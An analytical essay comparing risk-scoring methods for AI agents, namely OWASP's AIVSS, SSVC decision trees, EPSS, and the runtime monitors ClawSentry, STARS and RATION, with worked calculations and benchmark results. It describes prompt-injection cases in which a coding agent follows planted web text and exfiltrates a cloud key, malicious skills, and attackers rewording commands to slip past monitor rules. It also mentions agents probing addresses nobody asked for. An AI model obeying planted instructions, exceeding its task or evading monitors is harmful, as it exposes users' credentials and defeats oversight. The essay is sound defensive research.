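Two inputs to OWASP's goal manipulation example are questionable. OWASP records active user interaction in the CVSS vector because the attacker has to hold a conversation with the assistant. In CVSS, that metric covers people other than the attacker, so a corrected vector would give a CVSS score above 2.1. The rating of 1 for self-modification also looks too high. OWASP's reason is that the assistant updates its own goal, but its definition of a 1 requires an agent that can alter tools or control flow, or generate and run code. Changing only that rating to 0.5 would lower the factor sum to 6.0 and the final score to 6.7, which would move the finding from High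 to Medium.

### How the formula compresses CVSS scores

Suppose there is no effective mitigation, so that *M* is 1, and write *k* for *F*/10 × *ThM*. The formula then rearranges to

AIVSS = (1 − *k*) × *B* + 10 × *k*.

This is a weighted average of the CVSS score and the number 10, with *k* as the weight on the 10. For an agent with a factor sum of 8 and the default threat multiplier, *k* is 0.776, so the CVSS score has a weight of only about 22%. Two flaws in such an agent that differ by five points in CVSS differ by about 1.1 points in AIVSS.

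| Factor sum | Score of a CVSS 0.1 flaw | Score of a CVSS 5.0 flaw | What remains of a five-point CVSS gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 5.0 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| 8.0 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 9.5 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 0.4 |

At a factor sum of 8, even the most trivial flaw is rated High, and any flaw with a CVSS score of 5.4 or more is rated Critical. At 9.5, every flaw is rated Critical. These sums are realistic for powerful agents, and OWASP's examples range from 6.5 to 9.5.

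| OWASP's example | CVSS base | Factor sum | AIVSS | AIVSS band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | Critical |
| Supply chain risk | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | Critical |
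| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | High |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | High |

The CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, with three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. The AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks and assumed no mitigation in any of them, so they are not a fair sample of what an organisation would find. But the formula itself narrows the range of scores, and would do so for any set of flaws in agents with high factor sums.

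OWASP expects the uplift to change the order of findings as well as their scores, and tells teams to work from the AIVSS ranking instead of the CVSS ranking. In its examples, the order hardly changes. Cascading failures moves ahead of identity impersonation, and orchestration exploitation moves ahead of tool misuse after being tied with it. All four are Critical under AIVSS, and OWASP tells users to ignore differences within a band.

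AIVSS may rank the flaws in a single agent in the same order as CVSS. If every flaw has the same factor sum, threat multiplier and mitigation factor, a higher CVSS score always gives a higher AIVSS score, apart from ties after rounding. The formula is more useful for comparing agents. If a company has the same flawed library in twenty agents, CVSS base scores alone might not separate them, but the company could use the factor sums to decide which agent to fix first.

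When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP says the agent's powers are the main source of risk and the owner should limit them by reducing autonomy, restricting tools, shortening memory or adding human oversight. In OWASP's view, fixing the technical flaw alone will not reduce the risk much. In the goal manipulation example, a partial fix that lowered the CVSS score from 2.1 to 1.0 would lower the AIVSS score only to 6.7. Removing the assistant's long-term memory and its ability to modify itself would instead lower the factor sum to 4.5 and the AIVSS score to 5.5.

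This is reasonable advice for someone designing an agent, but it is weaker evidence about a particular flaw. The formula greatly raises the score of every minor flaw in a powerful agent, whether or not the agent's powers make that flaw worse. A flaw with a CVSS score of zero in an agent with a factor sum of 6.5 would still get an AIVSS score of 6.3.

### Problems with the factors

OWASP could argue that assessors should count only the factors relevant to the flaw, since it describes the uplift as specific to each vulnerability and its examples often follow that approach. In the untraceability example, a coding mistake leaves gaps in the logs of several agents, and OWASP rates language and context at 0 because neither is related to the mistake. But the rubric's definitions describe the agent rather than the flaw, so an assessor following them would give both factors a 1 if the agent takes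 natural-language instructions and reacts to broad signals. That would raise the factor sum from 6.5 to 8.5 and the score from 8.3 to 9.2, so assessors who agree on the facts could rate the same flaw either High or Critical.

The formula also weights all ten factors equally. An agent with long-term memory and read-only tools gets the same sum as an otherwise identical agent with no memory and full control of a cloud account, even though the second can do far more damage. OWASP publishes a matrix of the factors that matter most for each core risk, such as autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse, but the formula doesn't use it.

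Some factors may hardly distinguish one agent from another. Opacity gets a 1 in all ten examples, and autonomy gets a 1 in nine. If most agents built on language models would get these ratings, the two factors add a nearly constant amount to every sum and contribute to the crowding of scores at the top of the scale.

Other factors count harm that the CVSS score already includes. OWASP tells assessors to set the CVSS metrics for subsequent systems based on everything a compromised agent could reach through its tools, its delegated authority and its links to other agents. The tools, identity and multi-agent factors then raise the score again for the same reach. This double counting has little effect on very high CVSS scores, which are already near the maximum, but it could add a point or more to a score in the middle of the scale.

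Data sensitivity has no factor of its own and affects the score only through the CVSS ratings for loss of confidentiality. In many rows of Microsoft's table, by contrast, the class of data determines the grade. Two agents with identical tools and memory have the same factor sum, even if one works with payroll files and the other with published brochures. Their AIVSS scores can differ only if their CVSS scores do, and the formula shrinks that difference. If the payroll files raised the CVSS score by two points, the AIVSS score at a factor sum of 8 would rise by less than half a point.

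The formula also fits accidents awkwardly, because it requires a CVSS score and CVSS assumes an attacker. OWASP's catalogue includes accidents such as an agent misreading an instruction to clear a cache and deleting a root directory. For the logging mistake in the untraceability example, OWASP treated an ordinary user whose actions go unlogged as the attacker. An assessor could do something similar for an accidental deletion.

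### The effect of mitigation

The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, including the CVSS part. Since the score before mitigation cannot exceed 10, strong mitigation caps it at 6.7 and partial mitigation at 8.3. A flaw with strong mitigation can therefore rate no higher than Medium, and one with partial mitigation cannot rate Critical, no matter how severe the flaw is or how many attackers are using it.

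Strong mitigation can lower a flaw's score below its CVSS score, which conflicts with OWASP's description of the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor". The tool misuse flaw, for example, has a CVSS score of 9.4 but would score 6.6 with strong mitigation. In a less extreme example from Spektion, a CVSS score of 6.0, a factor sum of 7.0 and partial mitigation give 7.2. Strong mitigation would reduce that to 5.8, also below the CVSS score. With a factor sum of 8 and the default threat multiplier, strong mitigation gives every flaw with a CVSS score above about 6.1 a final score lower than its CVSS score.

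A lower score can be justified, since a control that reliably stops an agent from running untrusted code makes the tool misuse flaw less dangerous. But the formula uses a single number for every kind of control and every kind of flaw. A filter that blocks 99% of attempts and a sandbox that makes the worst outcome impossible could both count as strong, and both would reduce the score by 33%. The reduction is also the same for a flaw that produces inaccurate answers as for one that can shut down a city's water supply, which is OWASP's example of critical systems interaction.

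OWASP calls the lower limit of 0.67 provisional. The project's participants agreed on it as a starting value because they reasoned that no control can remove all the risk from systems whose behaviour is partly unpredictable. They plan to adjust it once organisations report how well their mitigations work. Until then, a team could keep the unmitigated score in a separate field, so that anyone who sees a 6.6 can also see that it was 9.9 before accounting for the sandbox.

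### Arithmetic on ordinal scores

A scale is ordinal if its values show only an order. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal because they show who beat whom, but not by how much. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a web tool for ranking flaws in AI systems, treats CVSS scores as ordinal and explains that the distance from 2.0 to 5.0 differs from the distance from 4.0 to 7.0.

If that is right, the distance to the top of the scale is not a quantity that can be divided up, so the expression 10 − *B* has no clear meaning. The factor sum has a similar problem, because the rubric places "partial" between "none" and "full" but doesn't establish that it is exactly half of full.

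The value assigned to partial factors can affect the ranking. Suppose two agents have the same flaw, with a CVSS score of 6.0. One agent has all ten factors in partial form, and the other has four in full and six not at all. With partial set at 0.5, their factor sums are 5.0 and 4.0, and their scores are 7.9 and 7.6. If OWASP had set partial at 0.3, which would keep the levels in the same order, the first agent's factor sum would be 3.0 and its score 7.2. The second agent would then rank higher, even though the factor ratings for both agents were unchanged.

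Other scoring systems do this too. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes OWASP's older Risk Rating, in which the assessor averages judged scores for the attacker and the vulnerability to get a likelihood, and technical and business scores to get an impact. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating for jailbreaks, or ways of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the assessor grades four components from 0 to 3 and adds up the results. The grade for how much capability an attacker gains limits the effect of the addition by setting both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. The Forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects comments.

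OWASP acknowledges part of the objection. It says that AIVSS scores are ordinal and that users should read them by band rather than average them across findings, so 9.4 and 9.7 count as equal but 6.8 and 7.2 do not. This advice prevents some misuse of the final score, but it can't fix the calculation, because the band depends on the same subtraction and sum. It also worsens the crowding by making seven of the ten examples equal. A rise from 8.9 to 9.2 changes the band, while the larger rise from 9.2 to 10.0 does not.

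Practitioners might accept questionable arithmetic if the scores predicted which flaws cause the most harm. OWASP's worked examples show how to calculate a score, but they can't show whether it predicts harm, because the scenarios are imagined and have no outcomes to compare it with.

### A decision tree that ends in an action

The AIVSS project is also working with industry and academic partners on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method that doesn't use scores. The assessor follows a decision tree of a few multiple-choice questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action. OWASP intends teams to use the tree with AIVSS to turn a severity band into a decision, but a team could also use it alone.

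CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, a page by the coordination centre for software vulnerabilities at Carnegie Mellon University, contains a tree for agents. The page is unfinished, with a placeholder where the introduction should be, but the table of outcomes is complete. The assessor answers three questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw? The answers are "none", "public proof of concept" and "active". A flaw with a well-known method of exploitation counts as having a public proof of concept.
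- How powerful is the agent? A "copilot" works under human oversight and has no right to execute code. A "specialist" has significant autonomy within a defined domain and can use powerful tools. A "prime mover" has broad autonomy and can direct other systems or change its own logic.
- How far could the harm spread? "Contained" harm stays within the agent, one user's data or a non-critical system. "Significant" harm reaches a major business function or a critical internal system. "Critical" harm threatens the whole organisation, public safety or critical infrastructure.

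The possible actions are to defer the fix, include it in scheduled maintenance, make it out of cycle (sooner than the normal schedule) or make it immediately.

The coding agent from the invented session, for example, has a flaw because it follows instructions in web pages while it has access to credential files. Prompt injection is a well-known method, so the answer to the first question is at least "public proof of concept". The agent is a specialist because it runs shell commands within software development. The last answer depends on what the cloud key unlocks. If the key opens only a developer's test account, the harm is contained and the action is "scheduled". If it opens a critical internal system, the harm is significant and the action becomes "out-of-cycle". If credible reports appear that attackers are using the method against real targets, the action for that system would become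 "immediate".

The table gives every outcome for a specialist agent.

| Exploitation | Contained harm | Significant harm | Critical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Public proof of concept | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Active | Out-of-cycle | Immediate | Immediate |

Evidence of attacks has a much larger effect in the tree than in AIVSS. When attackers begin to use a known exploit, the AIVSS multiplier rises from 0.97 to 1.00, which adds at most 0.3 to the score. In the tree, the same change moves the coding agent's flaw up a level, whatever the extent of the harm. The sensitivity of the data also has a direct effect, because critical harm includes a widespread data breach and contained harm covers a single user's data.

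The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses an SSVC tree with different questions. It has recorded answers to three of them for EchoLeak, on exploitation, automation and technical impact. An organisation has to answer the remaining question itself, which is how much its mission and the public's well-being depend on the affected system.

A decision tree still depends on judgement, because someone had to choose an action for each of the 27 combinations of answers in the CERT/CC table. Those choices also lean towards urgency. Only one combination leads to "defer", seven lead to "scheduled", eleven to "out-of-cycle" and eight to "immediate". No flaw in an agent above copilot level can be deferred. The combinations won't occur equally often, so an organisation with mostly constrained assistants might see a better spread. SSVC's designers describe their decision trees as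 hypotheses that need empirical testing before they can be considered fit for use, and the agent tree is newer than the ones they were describing.

The tree's advantage is that people can see and dispute its choices. If a security team thinks a specialist agent with a known exploit and critical harm deserves an immediate response, it can change that one cell. To get the same result from AIVSS, the team would have to alter a factor, a multiplier or a band boundary, any of which would affect the grades of other flaws.

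*AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* avoids the arithmetic in another way, by sorting. The user records whether each agentic risk factor is present in a system, absent, uncertain or not yet evaluated, and links the system's known vulnerabilities to the factors they affect. The tool drops any vulnerability-factor pair with an absent factor or a CVSS severity of "none". It lists pairs with a present factor first, then those with an uncertain factor, then those with an unevaluated one, and uses CVSS severity only to order the pairs within each group. This is a valid use of an ordinal scale, but a team that followed the list strictly would address a Low vulnerability linked to a confirmed factor before a Critical one linked to a factor that nobody has evaluated.

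These trees and lists are for deciding when to fix a flaw. An analyst looking at a session in progress has other options, such as stopping the agent or revoking its key, and a result of "scheduled" doesn't help while the agent is sending out data. AIVSS has the same limitation. OWASP recommends reassessing when the agent's tools, models or memory change, or when new attack patterns appear, whereas runtime scoring systems recalculate with each action.

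### Predicting exploitation from data

In both AIVSS and SSVC, an assessor places a flaw in one of three categories of exploitation. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Sophos illustrates how this differs from CVSS with two hypothetical flaws, one with a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS probability of 0.8%, and another with a CVSS score of 6.3 and an EPSS probability of 89.9%. Sophos suggests that a team might want to deal with the second flaw first.

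AIVSS would lead to a different decision. In an agent with a factor sum of 8 and no mitigation, the unlikely target would score 9.9 if the assessor selected "unreported", and the likely one would score 9.3 if the assessor selected "attacked". Both scores are Critical, and the flaw that attackers will probably ignore has the higher one. The threat multiplier affects only the uplift, so it has the least influence on the flaws with the highest CVSS scores. For the 9.8 flaw, moving from the lowest multiplier to the highest adds less than 0.1 before rounding.

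OWASP defends its high default multiplier by arguing that, for agents, the step from a proof of concept to a real attack is very small. Many attacks are written in ordinary language rather than code, and attackers can use other agents to turn a published description into a working exploit. OWASP may well be right about how easy these attacks are, but that doesn't establish whether anyone will carry them out against a particular product, which is the question EPSS addresses.

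Unlike severity scores, probabilities can be checked against records of attacks, averaged, and compared as ratios, so 20% is twice as likely as 10%. If EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a probability of 0.8% each, about eight of them should be exploited within 30 days. Sophos reports that EPSS's creators advise against multiplying an EPSS probability by a CVSS score to get a combined measure of risk, because CVSS is an ordinal ranking. They recommend considering the two numbers together but separately. For the same reason, an EPSS probability should not replace the AIVSS threat multiplier. A team could instead keep the probability and the severity score in separate columns and set a rule such as "fix first if the probability is above 10% and the harm would be significant".

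The main obstacle to using EPSS for agents is that it estimates probabilities only for published flaws with CVE numbers, such as EchoLeak. A company's own combination of an agent, a set of tools and a badly placed credentials file has no CVE number. The developer's company in the invented session would have to estimate the probability from its own records, for instance by counting how often its agents encounter planted instructions and how often they follow them.

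## Scoring each agent action while it runs

Runtime scoring systems rate an agent's tool calls one at a time, and a system that rates a call before the tool runs can prevent harm. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, including its formula, weights and thresholds.

ClawSentry is an open-source gateway that sits between a coding agent, such as Codex or Claude Code, and its tools. Each tool call waits until the gateway allows it, blocks it or defers it to a person. It is meant mainly to stop malicious skills, like the token-stealing one that Datadog analysed.

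### ClawSentry's six dimensions

The gateway first converts each call into a description of its effect, such as "delete this folder". The description is the same whether the agent types a shell command, runs a helper script or uses a built-in tool. ClawSentry then rates the action on six dimensions.

| Dimension | What it rates | Example of a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| D1, tool danger | What the tool can do | A shell acting on a system resource |
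| D2, target sensitivity | The security role of the file or resource | A password file or private key |
| D3, command danger | Destructive patterns in the command | Deleting a folder and everything in it |
| D4, accumulated session risk | Recent high-risk decisions and bursts of calls | Several risky actions before data leaves |
| D5, agent trust risk | How far the organisation trusts this agent and workspace | No trust information at all |
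| D6, injection evidence | Signs that planted text is steering the agent | A document with hidden instructions |

Two equations combine the ratings into a score, *S*:

*B* = *w123* × max(*D1*, *D2*, *D3*) + *w4* × *D4* + *w5* × *D5*

*S* = *B* × (1 + *λ* × *D6*/3)

In the high-security preset that the researchers tested, *w123* is 0.40, *w4* is 0.25, *w5* is 0.15 and *λ* is 0.70. A score of 0.50 is Medium, 1.20 is High and 1.80 is Critical.

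Of the first three dimensions, only the highest rating counts toward the score, because the three often describe the same act. A shell command that uploads a private key involves a dangerous tool, a sensitive target and a dangerous command, so adding the ratings would count one theft three times. AIVSS, by contrast, adds up all ten of its factors. The drawback of using the maximum is that once the tool has the top rating, the score is the same whether the command touches a scratch file or a private key.

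Injection evidence multiplies the rest of the score because planted text matters more when the agent is about to do something powerful. If *B* is zero, even the strongest injection evidence leaves the score at zero. This should reduce false alarms from agents that only read articles about prompt injection, but injection evidence also adds little to the score for the first, harmless-looking step of an attack.

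### One benign and one harmful action

Wang and colleagues do not state the ranges of the first five dimensions. The examples here use assumed ranges of 0 to 3 for D1, D2, D3 and D6, and 0 to 2 for D4 and D5. The individual ratings are also assumed.

In the benign case, a trusted agent edits a source file in its own project. The harmful case changes the invented coding session so that the agent has already copied the cloud key into an ordinary project file and now posts that file to the attacker's address.

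| Input | Editing a source file | Posting the copied key |
|---|---|---|
| Tool danger | 1 | 2 |
| Target sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Command danger | 0 | 2 |
| Accumulated session risk | 0 | 1 |
| Agent trust risk | 0 | 0 |
| Injection evidence | 0 | 3 |
| *B* | 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.40 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.05 |
| *S* | 0.40 × 1.00 = 0.40 | 1.05 × 1.70 = 1.785 |
| Grade | Low | High |

The theft scores just below Critical. A one-point increase in agent trust risk would raise it to 2.04, well inside the Critical band. The harmless edit would rise to 0.68, or Medium, if the agent made it after reading the same poisoned page.

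The theft scores 0 for target sensitivity because the monitor classifies the file as ordinary. Even if it recognised the key, the score would reflect the file's security role, not what the key unlocks. A key to a test account and a key to the production database could therefore get the same score, even though the potential damage is very different.

The accumulated session risk can also be too high or too low. By default, ten calls to one tool within five seconds set D4 to 2, which adds 0.50 to *B*. Agents work quickly, so ten harmless edits in a row could reach Medium on speed alone. In the benchmark runs, high-risk events stopped counting after 300 seconds, so an agent that paused for six minutes between steps would start again from zero. Operators can change both settings.

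The score also mixes severity with confidence. A less trusted agent that opens a private key with a read-only tool, with no sign of injection, scores 1.35 (D2 is 3 and D5 is 1). A trusted agent that runs an ordinary system command rated 2, just after reading a page full of hidden instructions, scores 1.36, and both calls are graded High. The first could be very harmful but may well be legitimate. An attacker probably caused the second, though it may do little damage. An analyst who sees only the score can't tell them apart, so an alert should also include the six ratings.

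### From fixed rules to a language model

ClawSentry doesn't send every call through the formula. A set of fixed rules comes first:

- If a high-danger tool acts on credentials or system files, or the gateway recognises a highly dangerous command, the call is Critical.
- If the agent only reads an ordinary project file, the call is Low unless there are signs of injection.
- If the call repeats something the gateway has already denied, the earlier denial counts against it.

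In the original version of the coding session, the agent's shell command posts the credentials file directly. The first rule would probably rate that command Critical without any scoring.

The fixed rules and the formula form the first tier, which needs no language model. Calls with an unclear purpose go to a second tier, where the gateway compares them with 25 attack patterns and asks a language model for a single judgement. Wang and colleagues based the patterns on OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The second tier can freely raise the first tier's grade. It can lower the grade only with a separately validated clearance for that call, and it can't override a fixed rule.

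The few calls that remain unclear go to a third tier, where a language model investigates over several turns, reading files and the session's history. It has no tools for running commands, writing files or using the network, because an attacker may have written some of what it reads. Planted text could still fool it into giving the gateway bad advice, but it can't do any damage itself.

ClawSentry has two other mechanisms outside the tiers. Before an agent first uses a skill, ClawSentry reviews the whole package and can refuse it. The gateway also keeps a record of what it has denied during a session, so that it can detect an agent trying to reach the same result with another tool or a reworded command. ClawSentry also checks tool results, but only after the tool has run, and the coding tools give it no way to withdraw a result the agent has already received.

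### What the evaluation found

Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry with five pairings of a coding tool and a model on two public benchmarks of malicious skills. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Test | Without ClawSentry | With ClawSentry |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, 180 obvious attacks (SkillInject) | 18.8–35.3% | 4.1–6.0% |
| Attack success, 139 hidden attacks (SkillInject) | 27.7–53.9% | 2.6–14.3% |
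| Attack success, 155 cases (SkillsSafety) | 33.5–49.7% | 9.1–15.0% |
| Harmless tasks completed, 58 tasks on four pairings | 100% | 98.2–100% |

The reductions are large and appear with every pairing. The SkillsSafety comparison is the less controlled of the two, because the researchers ran only the protected cases and took the unprotected figures from the benchmark's own publication. For one pairing, they could evaluate only 121 of the 155 protected cases.

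ClawSentry's false alarms on harmless work look rare, but the sample is small. About 3 of some 230 harmless runs failed with ClawSentry switched on, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4%. At those rates, an organisation with 100,000 sessions a day would see about 300 to 4,000 failed tasks each day.

The package review made more mistakes. In a separate test with 48 malicious and 53 clean packages, one model caught all 48 malicious packages and wrongly blocked 4 clean ones. Another caught 43 and wrongly blocked 3. Precision was high partly because about half the packages were malicious. If only one in a hundred were, the first model's precision would be about 12%.

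Agents also completed fewer of the user's legitimate tasks when a malicious skill was present. In a sample of 60 cases, they completed 30 with a clean skill, 19 with the malicious one, and 15 with the malicious one and ClawSentry running. Most of the loss came from the attack. In the tests, every deferral became a block because nobody was there to review it. A person might have approved some of those calls, but reviewing each one would have used part of the review budget.

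The score's contribution is harder to judge. Removing the package review raised attack success from 12.7% to 23.7%, and removing the memory of denied actions raised it to 19.3%, but the researchers report no comparable run without the formula or with different weights. The evaluation supports ClawSentry as a way to block attacks but doesn't validate its grades, because the researchers measured whether attacks succeeded, not whether calls graded High were worse than calls graded Medium.

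The tiers saved effort. Over 300 runs, ClawSentry processed 8,310 events, sending 1,036 to the second tier and 114 to the third. That makes 1,150 language model requests, or 13.8% of the number of events. This count excludes the 689 package reviews in those runs. All the runs came from attack cases, so the proportion might differ in ordinary work.

Wang and colleagues did not report how long the reviews took. They argue that the delay depends mostly on the queues and rate limits of the reviewing model's provider. But the delay matters as much as the number of reviews when an agent has to wait for each decision, so a team would have to measure it before adopting the system.

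The attacks in both benchmarks were also written without knowledge of ClawSentry. An attacker who has read its public rules could look for wordings that get past them.

### Capability risk and activation risk

In ClawSentry, one number reflects both a tool's general power and the circumstances of a particular call. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the two separately before combining them. Capability risk is what a skill could do, judging from its permissions, description and origin. Activation risk is how dangerous it would be to use the skill for the current request in the current session. A skill that runs shell commands has the same capability risk when it lists a folder as when it follows a planted instruction to collect passwords, but its activation risk is much higher in the second case.

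STARS calculates capability risk before the session starts. For activation risk, it rates five things:

- whether the request sounds destructive;
- whether the call's arguments are sensitive;
- whether earlier tool results came from trustworthy sources;
- whether risk has been building up over the session;
- whether untrusted content is flowing into something powerful, such as an outgoing message.

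The last stage puts both risks on a common scale and takes a weighted average.

To test the method, the researchers built a benchmark of 3,000 proposed skill calls, each labelled "allow", "escalate" or "block". They set aside two groups of 450. The first contained harmless requests and kinds of attack also found in the training data. The second contained only prompt injection attacks, which the training data did not include.

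Suppose reviewers can check only a tenth of the calls, which is 45 in each group, and they take the highest-scoring calls first. The table shows how many of those 45 would be dangerous, calculated from the published precision figures.

| How the calls are ordered | Familiar attacks | Unfamiliar injection attacks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 8 | about 16 |
| By capability risk | about 9 | about 4 |
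| By activation risk | 8 | 24 |
| By the combined score | 9 | 25 |

None of the scores was much better than chance on familiar attacks. On the unfamiliar injection attacks, activation risk helped noticeably, but capability risk was worse than picking calls at random. The dangerous calls in that group apparently did not stand out by their permissions, which is consistent with attacks that use the agent's own privileges.

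Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration, or how closely the scores matched the target values. They used expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the two on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

| Score | Error on familiar attacks | Error on unfamiliar injection attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability risk | 0.149 | 0.298 |
| Activation risk | 0.216 | 0.289 |
| Combined score | 0.277 | 0.298 |

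Capability risk had the lowest error on familiar attacks even though it hardly ranked them. Similarly, a weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day may be right on average, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet. The combined score found the most dangerous calls among the unfamiliar attacks, but its gap of about 0.3 is too wide to read a score of 0.6 as a 60% chance of harm. A team with a fixed review budget can still use the order, but acting on every call above a certain score requires better calibration.

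The researchers had no independent human ratings of risk on a continuous scale, so they created the target values by assigning 0, 0.5 and 1 to the "allow", "escalate" and "block" labels and adjusting these numbers with a formula. The formula uses some of the same kinds of evidence as the scores, including permissions and context. The combined score was still the best at finding dangerous calls when the researchers used the labels alone.

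Dangerous calls were also far more common in the benchmark than they would be in practice, making up 36% of the injection group. The 45 calls with the highest combined scores included 25 of the 164 dangerous calls (15%) and 20 of the other 286 (7%). If the earlier example's 100,000 sessions made one call each, and 10 of those calls were dangerous, a cut-off with the same rates would produce about 7,000 false alerts a day and catch one or two of the dangerous calls. STARS could help to order alerts that another method has already narrowed down, but it is much too imprecise to search all of an organisation's traffic.

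The choice of threshold matters as much as the ranking. Zhang and colleagues compared two settings that ranked the calls equally well but used different thresholds. On the unfamiliar attacks, the cautious setting caught 16% of malicious calls and blocked no legitimate ones. The aggressive setting caught 52% but also blocked 34% of legitimate calls. Neither would suit an agent working unattended on important systems.

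### Quantities that build up over a session

Some harm is visible only when an agent's actions are counted together. An agent may have permission to restart a service, and a single restart is harmless, but planted text that makes the agent restart it every minute will keep the service offline. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) use this example in *RATION* to argue that a monitor should count what an agent does over a whole task. Their system keeps a separate running total for each quantity and doesn't combine the totals into one score.

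Before a task starts, a language model turns any limits stated in the user's request into rules. The agent hasn't read anything from outside yet, so text planted in a web page can't influence these rules. RATION also adds rules based on past sessions with similar tasks.

| Rule | Example | If the agent breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed values | E-mail only the person the user named | Block |
| Limit on one action | Transfer at most $200 at a time | Block |
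| Limit on a total | Send at most three e-mails | Block |
| Allowed tools | Use only calendar tools for scheduling | Block |
| Usual amount of activity | Stay within the normal number of tool calls | Hold the call and ask the agent to reconsider |

The last rule is a soft threshold, which RATION applies to the total number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact an outside party, and the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). It sets each threshold at the 95th percentile of past harmless sessions of the same type. Organisations can add other quantities. A company worried about bulk data theft might count the customer records an agent reads, and set a much lower threshold for fixing a bug than for preparing a sales report.

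Each time an agent crosses a soft threshold, RATION multiplies that threshold by 1.5 so that it doesn't interrupt at every step. If the limit for a task is 8 calls that change something, RATION holds the ninth and raises the limit to 12. The next two crossings raise it to 18 and then 27. An agent that made 100 such calls would be interrupted seven times without being stopped. Soft thresholds therefore work only if the agent changes course when asked. They will also interrupt some harmless work, since by definition about one in twenty past sessions exceeded each threshold.

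Du and colleagues tested RATION on four prompt injection benchmarks. The attack success rate fell from 38.7% to 16.5% on DTap, the hardest of the four, and from 46.8–62.5% to 1.4% or less on the other three. Agents completed about as many harmless tasks as before, although one benchmark was too small to rule out a moderate loss.

On a benchmark called AgentDyn, the researchers switched the rules on one group at a time.

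| Rules in force | Attack success | User's task completed despite the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| The user's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Plus the user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Plus the allowed tools | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Plus the soft thresholds | 1.4% | 57.3% |

The fixed rules accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. The soft thresholds stopped most of the remaining attacks, but they also interrupted more legitimate work. In another test, on the telecoms part of DTap, the soft thresholds did not reduce attack success, although agents completed slightly more of their tasks.

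RATION can also catch harm that involves no attacker. In one scenario, an agent requested a web page, got a "not found" error, and began probing addresses that nobody had asked it to visit. The probing happened in 83% of runs without a defence and in none with RATION.

RATION would have difficulty with the invented coding session. A request to fix a failing build specifies no recipients or limits, and the agent needs a shell for the job, so the shell would be among the allowed tools. Stealing the key takes only one file read and one network request, too little activity to cross a threshold. ClawSentry's rule about credential files would be more useful here. RATION is better suited to catching an agent that sends 400 e-mails when the user asked for one.

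### Actions to forbid at any score

A scoring formula lets one consideration outweigh another, but some actions are so dangerous that nothing should outweigh the danger. For example, a trusted agent's first command might erase a server, with no sign of injection. On the assumed scales, the command danger is 3 and the other terms in ClawSentry's formula could add nothing, so the score would be 0.40 × 3 = 1.20. That is High, well below the 1.80 needed for Critical. Only the fixed rule about dangerous commands makes the call Critical. Raising the weight on command danger would fix this case, but it would also raise the scores of many ordinary shell commands.

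*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) answers the objection by using rules and scores for different purposes. Fixed checks enforce non-negotiable rules, such as a ban on sending personal data to an outside domain without explicit approval. The score applies only to actions that the rules permit, so a low score can never override a ban. It determines whether a permitted action needs extra approval or more detailed logging.

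Their paper reviews the literature and contains no experiments, but RATION's results fit the paper's advice, since the fixed rules prevented most of the attacks. ClawSentry follows the same principle and does not let a language model overturn a fixed rule.

One weakness of fixed rules is that an attacker can reword a forbidden action. When Wang and colleagues tested open-source rules that look for dangerous patterns in individual commands, attack success fell only from 58.3% to 57.1%. Rules that check an action's effect, such as where the data is going, are harder to evade than rules that check how the command is written. RATION's limits check effects, because they look at the actual recipient or amount in each call.

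RATION uses a language model to extract limits from the user's request. If the model's output is invalid twice in a row, the task goes ahead without those limits. That may be acceptable for a user's preference about e-mail, but a company's ban on exporting payroll data should not depend on the extraction succeeding. The company would have to write that rule itself and apply it to every task.

Strict rules also need exceptions. ClawSentry treats certain system folders as sensitive, but the SkillsSafety tasks required agents to work in some of them. The researchers gave the gateway a list of permitted files for each case through a channel that the agent and its web pages could not reach. Companies would need similar lists for agents that deploy software or rotate passwords, and a mistake in a list would either block legitimate work or allow access to files that should be protected.

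Per-call rules also miss harm from a combination of permitted actions, and linking those actions to one session does not always reveal it. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, e-mail and contacts, which might infer a relationship that none of those sources reveals alone. Counting records would not catch this, because the agent may need only four. The reviewers suggest tracking where information came from and where it goes, but they describe the available methods as research directions, not settled answers.

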